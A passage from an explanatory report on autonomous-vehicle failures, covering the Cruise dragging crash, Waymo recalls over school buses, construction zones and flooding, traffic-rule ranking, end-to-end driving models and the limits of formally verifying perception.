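Software labels events as well as objects. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then labelled the collision a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

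Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary, the car had accurately detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. The Nissan then launched her into the Cruise car's path, and Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her. Exponent attributed the dragging to the car labelling the collision a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

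In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the same events from Exponent's redacted report and a law firm's companion report, and put more of the blame on what the car did earlier. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and at first she was in the car's lane. The software predicted she would be clear in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in front of it. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The car's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.

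A Nissan hit a pedestrian 2.9 seconds before a Cruise self-driving car did, in full view of one of the Cruise car's cameras. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car stopped tracking her, then labelled and tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Koopman's reading of Exponent's figures, immediate braking would have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

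The lost track also helps to explain the wrong label. The software classified the collision partly from tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body was hiding much of the woman from its lidar. After stopping, the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither labelled nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

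The two accounts agree about the side-impact label but disagree about whether the first contact was avoidable. Koopman has the better case, though only if the car is held to a machine's standard, because no human driver could have braked the instant the pedestrian entered the lane. But a cautious driver might have slowed several seconds earlier on seeing someone stranded in traffic, without needing to predict accurately where the Nissan would throw her.

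Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, quotes the company's statement that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The update changes the action that followed the label. Koopman would go further and forbid a car to move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous.

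### Chains, gates and the problem of placing a fault

The Tempe and Cruise investigators had detailed logs but still argued about causes. Public documents on less serious crashes contain much less information. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars were involved in at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA listed seven of them in a request to Waymo, and Waymo disclosed nine more.

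Waymo filed a safety recall in May 2025 covering 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software. The company attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The form's separate field for the cause contains "NR", for "not reported".

That "or" covers faults in nearly the whole system. A thin chain returns few lidar echoes, so perception might have missed it. Perception might also have detected the chain but labelled it as something harmless, such as a twig. Or it might have labelled the chain correctly, and the planner might have treated the gap underneath as open road. These faults need different repairs, but they look the same to a bystander, who sees only the car hit the chain. Engineers with the logs could presumably tell which fault caused any one collision.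 But the 16 collisions involved different barriers and may not share a single cause, so the wording may be accurate as well as cautious. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA cited this recall when it closed its investigation that July.

A crash can originate in perception even when the label is right. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur when perception gave a pole a low "damage score", among other conditions. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, concludes that the car had correctly labelled the object "utility pole". If so, the mistake was in a number attached to the label,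 and a test that checked only labels would have missed it.

In July 2026, Waymo used similar wording to explain why its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributed the problem to the cars giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

### Passing on more than one label

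The least drastic remedy is for perception to send the planner a probability for each possible label, rather than just the label "bicycle". The system then makes forecasts under all of them.

Suppose that 2.5 seconds before the Tempe impact, when the car still had room to stop, the software had given probabilities of 0.6 for bicycle, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.2 for other. Suppose also that a pedestrian in that position had a 0.5 chance of crossing. Even if the other two labels implied no danger, the chance of someone walking into the car's path would have been 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, which is 100 times the illustrative braking threshold of 0.001. The software instead used a single label and estimated the danger as zero.

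Keeping several possible labels for each object takes more computation. Fifty objects with four possible labels and three possible paths each need 600 forecasts, and if two of the objects might react to each other, that pair alone has 144 combinations. The probabilities must also be roughly calibrated, and they don't help when the object moves unlike anything on the list. Uber's fix, which kept an object's track whatever its label, was simpler and might have provided much of the same benefit.

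Waymo's perception model now sends later parts of the system both a conventional set of objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers it learns to compute from the sensor readings. Embeddings are richer than probabilities, and can in principle preserve the fact that something looks partly like a cyclist and partly like a person on foot, even if nobody decided beforehand that this mattered. Waymo gives no figures for how much embeddings improve its forecasts, and engineers can't read them the way they can read labels.

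### Maps of occupied space

A self-driving car can use an occupancy map to avoid collisions without labeling objects. The system divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid.

In the classic version, the system stores the odds that each cell is occupied and updates them with every reading. Suppose a cell starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and a certain lidar echo is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. One such echo raises the odds to 4 to 9 (0.31), and another raises them to 16 to 9 (0.64). This method treats the echoes as independent evidence, so a persistent error counts as confirmation, just as it does when the system waits for more frames.

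In the Cruise crash, the software had nearly lost track of the pedestrian but still detected "occupied space" ahead, which triggered steering and braking. By Koopman's account, the system treated the unidentified obstacle as something that might be a vulnerable person, which was a good rule, but it responded only a quarter of a second before impact. A plain occupancy map describes where things are now, and by the time a pedestrian occupies the cells in front of a car, it may be too late to stop. Some versions also estimate a velocity for each cell, which would help with someone walking steadily across a road but would help little with someone standing at the kerb who is about to step off.

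Small objects are also hard to represent. A chain one centimetre thick fills very little of any 20-centimetre cell it passes through. Smaller cells would represent the chain better, but a space 100 metres square and 4 metres high already contains 5 million 20-centimetre cells, and halving their width would multiply that number by eight.

A map of occupied space also doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block. A car that stopped for every bag, puff of steam and overhanging leaf would often brake needlessly, which is itself risky, so the system needs to estimate what it can safely drive through. Waymo's damage score seems to be such an estimate, and the utility pole crash shows that it can fail too. Occupancy is therefore most useful as a backstop, and the system still has to rely mainly on labels for forecasting.

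### From sensors to path in one trained system

A more radical remedy is an end-to-end network like Tesla's, in which no engineer decides what information passes from perception to planning. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes one such research model, EMMA, which takes in camera images and text and outputs the car's future positions.

Many recent designs are vision-language-action models. These take in images and text, and produce both written reasoning and a driving path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives a detailed account of one, which works in four steps:

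1. An encoder turns the camera images into short lists of numbers that a language model can process. The main experiments used two front-facing cameras.
2. The language model combines these with the car's recent motion and writes a brief explanation, such as that the car should yield at a stop sign because another vehicle arrived first.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair sets the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second.
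4. Equations for the motion of a simple vehicle convert these values into a path about six seconds long.

All this takes 99 milliseconds on board a car. Because step 3 starts from random numbers, the model can produce distinct alternatives, such as one path to the left of a fallen branch and another to the right, instead of their average.

Nvidia drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. For 700,000 clips, people or other AI models explained what the driver did and why. Each explanation could name at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight steering decisions. So the training data again contains discrete labels, but they now describe the car's manoeuvre. The causes given for a decision can be anything in the scene, and the final path is continuous.

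The last round of training rewarded the model on three measures. Another AI model scored the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program checked whether the explanation and the path agreed, for example whether the car slowed down when the explanation described slowing down. The third measure covered how close the path was to the human driver's, how smooth it was and whether there were any collisions.

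When a driving model learned to write explanations as well as predict paths, the average error of the best of its six predicted paths fell from 0.99 metres to 0.87 on difficult recorded scenes. This measure is generous because a real car has to pick one path without knowing which is best. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths. But the test used only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, so these percentages may be based on a few cases. The simulated traffic also followed its recorded movements whatever the car did.

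The argument for end-to-end systems is that a trained system can use evidence no one thought to list. It has no table of goals that makes it assume a bicycle will stay in its lane, and no programmed rule that erases an object's track. But it may do no better with a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road if its training data included few such scenes. Nvidia describes end-to-end systems as fragile in dangerous situations where training examples are scarce, and proposes written reasoning as a way to improve them.

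### What becomes harder to inspect

After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the system's labels and forecasts to a tenth of a second and find the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. A pure end-to-end system has no equivalent record. Its log might contain the camera images, the chosen path and the millions of internal numbers computed between them, but an investigator can show that the path was wrong much more easily than explain why.

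Written reasoning appears to fill this gap only if it influences the car's path. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could have either without the other. In their human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning was only inconsistently linked to better paths.

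Two tests of a later Nvidia model, Alpamayo 1.5, gave opposite results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted conflicting explanations into the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The model's paths were nearly identical as long as it had the camera images or the car's recent motion, and the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo in any configuration. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites another benchmark, VLADriveBench, which altered the reasoning in a driving simulator and found that the reasoning shaped Alpamayo's actions but not those of a different model, ORION.

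As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, Alpamayo's action expert has access to everything the language model has processed, including the written reasoning, the images and the car's motion. After training, it may use the text or ignore it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that in some other designs the path does not explicitly depend on the text, partly because writing out the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests the link between text and path more directly, by removing the object named in the reasoning and checking whether both change. Until such tests agree, an investigator should not accept the model's explanation of a crash as a record of what caused it.

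Waymo's main argument against pure end-to-end driving is the risk of unexplained failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president for onboard software, told Axios that such systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end driving, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo hasn't published a comparison that would let outsiders check Thirumalai's claim.

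The difference is smaller in practice than the argument implies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a model trained end to end now controls Waymo's commercial fleet too. Waymo gave up most of its specialised modules because they had become unmaintainable, and it now prefers to learn from data what is relevant. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. A slower vision-language part interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, and can prompt the car to take another route. A decoder uses the output of both parts to forecast other road users' movements and generate paths.

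Waymo still departs from the pure end-to-end design mainly by keeping explicit objects, which the onboard check uses and which let simulation run with less computation. This is a sensible compromise, and probably the better choice for a driverless taxi while nobody can reliably tell from inside the network why it produced a given path. But it brings back some of the old weakness of object lists. If a chain across a driveway never becomes an object, a check that relies on the list has no basis for rejecting a path through it.

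## When traffic rules conflict or their conditions are unclear

A self-driving car can label everything around it correctly and still break the law, because it must also work out which traffic rules apply and which takes priority when two conflict. Most traffic rules have a discrete form. For example, American school buses have a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that the driver swings out from the side of the bus, with red lights flashing, while children get on or off. When the arm is out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. But the car's perception gives only a graded estimate of whether the arm is out.

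The rule on stopping for school buses also has exceptions and can conflict with other rules. In Texas, a driver who has stopped for a school bus may go on once the bus moves off, its signals stop or its driver waves the car through. Many states exempt traffic on the far side of a divided road. Drivers must also make way for ambulances, and a car stopped for a school bus may be unable to make way for an ambulance behind it without breaking the school bus rule.

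A driverless car that wrongly passes a school bus may have misperceived the situation, for example by missing the stop arm. It may have detected the arm but wrongly ranked making way for another vehicle above staying stopped. Or it may have given a graded response, such as creeping past at 5 mph, when the rule required a full stop. Engineers would fix these faults in different parts of the system, but it is often unclear from the public documents which one occurred.

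### A rule in temporal logic

Before a program can check whether a car obeys a rule, someone has to write the rule down exactly. One language for this is temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to check programs. The school bus rule needs three statements, each of which is true or false at any moment:

- *a*: a school bus ahead has stopped and its signals are active.
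- *x*: the car is driving past the bus.
- *r*: the car is free to go, because the signals have stopped, the bus has moved off or its driver has waved the car through.

The rule is then

**G** (*a* → (¬*x* **W** *r*)).

Here **G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and **W** means "until, or for ever if that moment never comes". In words, whenever a stopped bus has its signals on, the car does not drive past until the car is free to go. If the signals come on at second 0 and go off at second 20, a car that passes at second 12 breaks the rule, and one that passes at second 21 obeys it. A program can run this check on every recorded journey, and a planner can use it to reject a path before the car drives it.

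Writing the rule exactly exposes gaps that people normally fill with common sense. Suppose a car at 35 mph is 10 metres from the bus when the signals come on. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 17 metres to stop, so it cannot obey the rule. An engineer could apply the rule only when the car can stop by braking at, say, 3 m/s², which takes about 41 metres at that speed. A regulator may choose a different limit. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about every case of passing a school bus that was "commencing the extension of a stop arm", with no exception for a car that was already too close to stop.

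It also matters whether a rule says "until" or "while". AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then hid the officer and the way looked clear. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the same outline and reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. If the rule is to stay stopped until the officer waves the car on, the car must keep waiting even when it can't see the officer. The car behaved as if the rule were to stay stopped only while an officer was signalling, so that the obligation ended once traffic hid the officer.

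Temporal logic can't determine whether *a* is true. If the system estimates a 0.7 probability that the signals are active, it still needs a threshold to convert that to true or false. A car that wrongly records *a* as false can illegally pass the bus even though its logged values satisfy the formula.

### Ranked rules

The formula also gives no guidance when the car cannot obey every rule at once. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, proposed ranking the rules in what they called a rulebook. Each rule gives every possible path a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. The school bus rule could be written like this:

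violation = metres the car drives past its stopping point before it is free to go.

In the simplest version, the planner compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. Censi and colleagues also allowed rules to share a rank or have no fixed order. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus, and the software predicts that waiting will block the bus for 20 seconds.

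| Rule, highest first | Stay stopped | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody (predicted impact speed) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay stopped for a school bus (metres driven too early) | 0 | 30 |
| Do not block a priority vehicle (seconds of blocking) | 20 | 0 |

The two paths tie on the first rule. Staying stopped has the lower score on the second, so the car stays stopped and the third rule has no effect. If the engineers swapped the second and third rules, the same car with the same perception would drive on.

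A strict ranking is easy to inspect, but it handles small risks badly. Suppose a car has a two-in-a-million chance of a collision if it stays in its freeway lane beside a lorry, and a one-in-a-million chance if it moves into an empty lane that workers have coned off. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting closures, the car moves into the closed lane to reduce its risk by one in a million. Engineers can set the planner to treat such small differences as ties, but then they have to choose another threshold for how small a difference must be.

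The alternative is to add up weighted penalties, as many planners do with comfort and progress. If each metre driven too early counts 10 and each second of blocking counts 1, driving on adds a penalty of 300 in the example. The car would pass the bus if it expected the blocking to last more than five minutes. That might be reasonable behind a bus with a jammed stop arm, where a strict ranking would leave the car waiting until someone intervened. But with weights, a long enough predicted delay can override any safety rule, and the prediction may be wrong.

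Waymo hasn't published how its software represents traffic rules, and a system that learns from examples may represent some of them only implicitly. Such a system can still follow the wrong rule when two conflict.

### School buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a driverless Waymo car in Georgia. The car came out of a side street on the right of a school bus that was letting pupils off. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to the pupils and then passed the extended stop arm. The arm was on the left side of the bus, so the car may not have had a clear view of it from where it started, but it kept going after it rounded the front.

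That December, Waymo filed a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a conflict between stopping for school buses and staying out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

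The feature for not impeding priority vehicles existed before the fault appeared, and the table above shows how this could happen. Suppose the lower two rules were always in the wrong order. While the software correctly predicted that the bus would stay put, the blocking time was zero whether the car stayed or went, so the two paths tied on that rule and the school bus rule kept the car stopped. Once the new method predicted that the bus was trying to move, the paths no longer tied, and the wrong order took effect. With the right order, the car would have stayed stopped despite the bad prediction.

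The recall report therefore suggests that the software wrongly ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped, and that a prediction error exposed this fault. In most of these encounters, the car had presumably recognised the bus and its signals, since it had begun to yield. Waymo's update corrected the ranking, but it also included unspecified "other enhancements" around school buses, so there may have been other problems.

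In the earliest event that Waymo traced to this behaviour, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations, all issued for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. NHTSA put Waymo's operations at two million miles a week at the time, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a test drive could easily miss the fault.

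When Waymo announced the recall, it considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin incident described earlier happened five weeks later, on 12 January 2026, when a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

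The bus had stopped on an undivided street with two through-lanes in each direction. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent its question, and a fourth car passed before the answer arrived. The Waymo car then set off, and the car behind it followed. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them presumably driven by people.

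The November fix could not have helped here. It gave staying stopped priority over moving on when a bus had active signals, but the human agent misperceived that condition and told the car there was no such bus. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB is still investigating, and its preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer.

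The car also seems to have treated the agent's answer as final, when it could have used it as further evidence. Suppose the car had put the chance of an active school bus at 0.9, and that agents answer "No" wrongly for one in 50 active buses and rightly for 49 in 50 other vehicles. After a "No", the odds of an active bus fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of 0.16. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 0.01, so it should have kept waiting and looked again.

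Austin's school district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

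That is some evidence of improvement, but citations are a poor measure because a violation counts only if someone catches it, often with a camera on the bus, and issues a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be the number of wrongful passes per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus, but neither the recall report nor Waymo's November statement gives a figure.

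The causes of the later incidents are also unsettled. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that identifying them is one of NHTSA's stated aims for the query. In some incidents, a remote agent may have given another wrong answer, which would not indicate a fault in the software's ranking. Others may show that the ranking still fails in situations the fix did not cover.

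### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software, but more cars entered closed lanes that autumn. The table's dates up to June come from Waymo's report to NHTSA. The later dates come from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and two articles on the November recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

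| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software across the driverless fleet. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
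| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes, presumably including three cars that enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Waymo makes a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that workers have coned off. |
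| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy. |

Waymo's July report says the six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps, so they misperceived the condition. For the seven in the Bay Area, the report gives only the "and/or" explanation quoted earlier, so the public record doesn't show whether those cars misperceived the closure, ranked it below other hazards, or did both.

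Either explanation is plausible. Cones along a closed freeway lane can stand tens of metres apart, so a car easily fits between them. A map of occupied space shows a row of cones as a few small objects with open road between them, but drivers treat the row as a wall because they know the convention. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Phil Koopman, whose reconstruction of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, told The Verge that Waymo had struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end learning. On this view, a system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting. However, Koopman is an outside observer, and Waymo's reports do not mention end-to-end learning.

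A ranking fault could produce the same path. If the software gave too much weight to a slow lorry or a car drifting over the line, it would rate an empty lane beyond the cones as safer. Ranking closures above every other hazard would also be wrong, because a driver is right to swerve between two cones to avoid a certain crash if nobody is working there, but not to get a little further from a lorry. The ranking therefore has to depend on how serious the other hazard is, which the car must also estimate.

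The June update addressed both faults. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. As a sensible precaution, it also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This makes the autumn incidents hard to interpret, because either part of the update could have failed. Wilkins quotes the official documents on "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a phrase that again covers both perception and response.

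The response may have been wrong as well. Waymo's July report describes cars that entered construction zones and drove "at speed". Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. One would expect a car that had not recognised the closure at all to speed up, but a car moving away from some other hazard might do the same.

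Confusion is more dangerous on a freeway than in town. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 9 metres from 25 mph. If a remote agent takes ten seconds to answer a question, a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 290 metres before the answer arrives.

Waymo's change of 6 November was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, so it could work only where the company knew about a closure in advance. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes. The reports do not explain why the change failed, but a schedule of planned works can't cover a closure that starts early or moves.

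In the highway patrol incident, the rule had no sign or cone to detect. Officers were running a traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first encountering a traffic break without knowing what it was, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. A graded response was enough there, because a driver who stays behind the police obeys the rule without having to identify it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the Waymo car failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or recognised them and treated them as slow traffic to overtake.

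California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both November incidents in its order and called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, and despite an earlier restriction. The order will stay in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo has continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Rivers, and the recall had only kept the cars off freeways.

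### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo said the defect was that its cars might slow but not stop for a potentially impassable lane on higher-speed roads.

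Slowing down is often a good compromise, as it was for the shape at the roadside, but it helps little in deep water, because moving water a foot or so deep can carry away a small car at any speed. Take the same penalties as before: 1 for a needless stop, 1,000 for driving into the hazard at full speed and 0.1 for slowing. Slowing was the best choice in doubtful cases when it averted nine-tenths of the harm. If it averts only a tenth, its average penalty is 0.1 + 900*p*, where *p* is the probability that the water is too deep. Continuing at full speed is then best when *p* is below 0.001 and stopping is best when it is above, so slowing down and driving in is never the best choice.

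The way engineers score a violation can build this mistake into a ranked rule. If the score for entering deep water is the car's speed on entry, a planner can halve the violation by halving that speed, and it may accept the remaining half in order to make progress. If the score is 1 for entering and 0 for staying out, slowing down doesn't reduce the violation unless the car stops before it reaches the water.

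Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a response wrongly scaled to the danger, since the car detected the danger and Waymo named no competing rule. Other faults are still possible. "Potentially" may mean that the car gave the danger a low probability, in which case it partly misperceived the water. The defect appeared only on higher-speed roads, where stopping carries more risk of a collision from behind, so the software may have ranked that risk too high. The car may also have detected the water too late to stop gently. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop, and Waymo's report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water.

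From the day of the incident, Waymo's interim remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This replaced the car's judgement about the water in front of it with a discrete cut-off that people set in advance. It was a reasonable stopgap, but it left the car's response to water unchanged, and the May report described the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one. Later in May, with the restrictions already in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

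## What verification means for a learned driving system

Most of the faults described so far became known only after a car had made the mistake on a public road. Engineers would prefer to rule out such faults in advance by mathematical proof, as chip designers routinely do for parts of integrated circuits.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do, and verification checks whether the system meets it. A system can pass verification and still be dangerous if the specification leaves out something important. Validation is meant to catch such gaps.

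Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and the property to verify, Φ. The answer is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a particular run in which the system violates the property. In symbols, the claim to prove is

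*E*, *S* ⊨ Φ,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Wing, in *Trustworthy AI*, applies the same kind of formula to a self-driving car. The system is the car, and the environment includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

Suppose engineers require the car to stop short of anything in its path that its software labels "pedestrian", whenever the brakes make that physically possible. They may well be able to prove that the car meets this requirement, because it concerns only the planner and the brakes. Now suppose a woman pushes a bicycle across the road, as in Tempe, and the software labels her "bicycle" and "other" but never "pedestrian". The car hits her without violating the specification, because the requirement to stop never applied. The proof is still correct, but validation failed, because the specification should have required the car to stop for people however the software labels them.

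If the engineers change "anything labelled 'pedestrian'" to "any person", the specification is much closer to what the public wants. But the proof must now cover perception as well, and a common argument holds that this is out of reach:

1. A proof needs a specification.
2. A specification for perception would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has such a definition.
3. A proof also needs a model of the environment, and nobody can model everything that may appear on a road.
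4. The network is too large to analyse exhaustively.

The conclusion is probably right for now, but mainly because the environment is hard to model. The missing definition is part of that problem, and the size of the network matters less than it once did.

### Defining a pedestrian

A proof needs a specification, but the specification doesn't have to be complete. Engineers can prove that the car never accelerates during an emergency stop, for example, without writing down everything a good driver does. Partial verification is useful because each such proof rules out one kind of fault, though full verification would need much more.

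A more serious obstacle is that nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. To specify a sorting program, it's enough to say that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. But a pedestrian may fill 2,000 pixels or 20, in any colours, standing or crouching, in sunlight or half hidden behind a postbox. "How do you specify 'a car'?", Seshia asks in a set of slides, and a person is no easier. Developers train perception on examples because they can't write the rule. A collection of labelled images can't replace that rule, since it gives the right answer only for the images in it.

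Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole car and not try to specify perception exactly. Their example is a requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from any object, which can be stated in metres without mentioning pixels. A practical version would need some categories of object, because a car may drive over a plastic bag, but engineers could define those by what is physically there.

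This is a good answer to the question of what to prove, but the missing definition comes back in the proof itself. The car's movements depend on what perception reports, which depends on the pixels. So the proof has to establish which pixels a person at a given spot can produce. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write this relationship as

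*o* = *g*(*s*, *e*),

where *o* is the camera image, *s* is the true state, such as where the person is, and *e* is everything else that affects the image. Writing down *g* for every person, coat and kind of weather would amount to defining "pedestrian" in pixels.

Researchers have tried using an image generator as *g*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that prove or refute statements about neural networks. One test joins a generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The programs had to prove or refute 21 statements that, whenever these five inputs stay within small ranges, the estimated distance stays within a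 slightly wider range. The best programs proved 8, refuted 12 and left one undecided.

In this test, "a vehicle at 20 metres" is defined exactly in pixels as any picture the generator can produce for that distance. But the pictures are at most 64 pixels square, and a generator can produce only the kinds of scene it has learned. A similar proof for pedestrians would cover a woman pushing a bicycle at night only if the generator could produce realistic pictures of her.

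### Modelling the road

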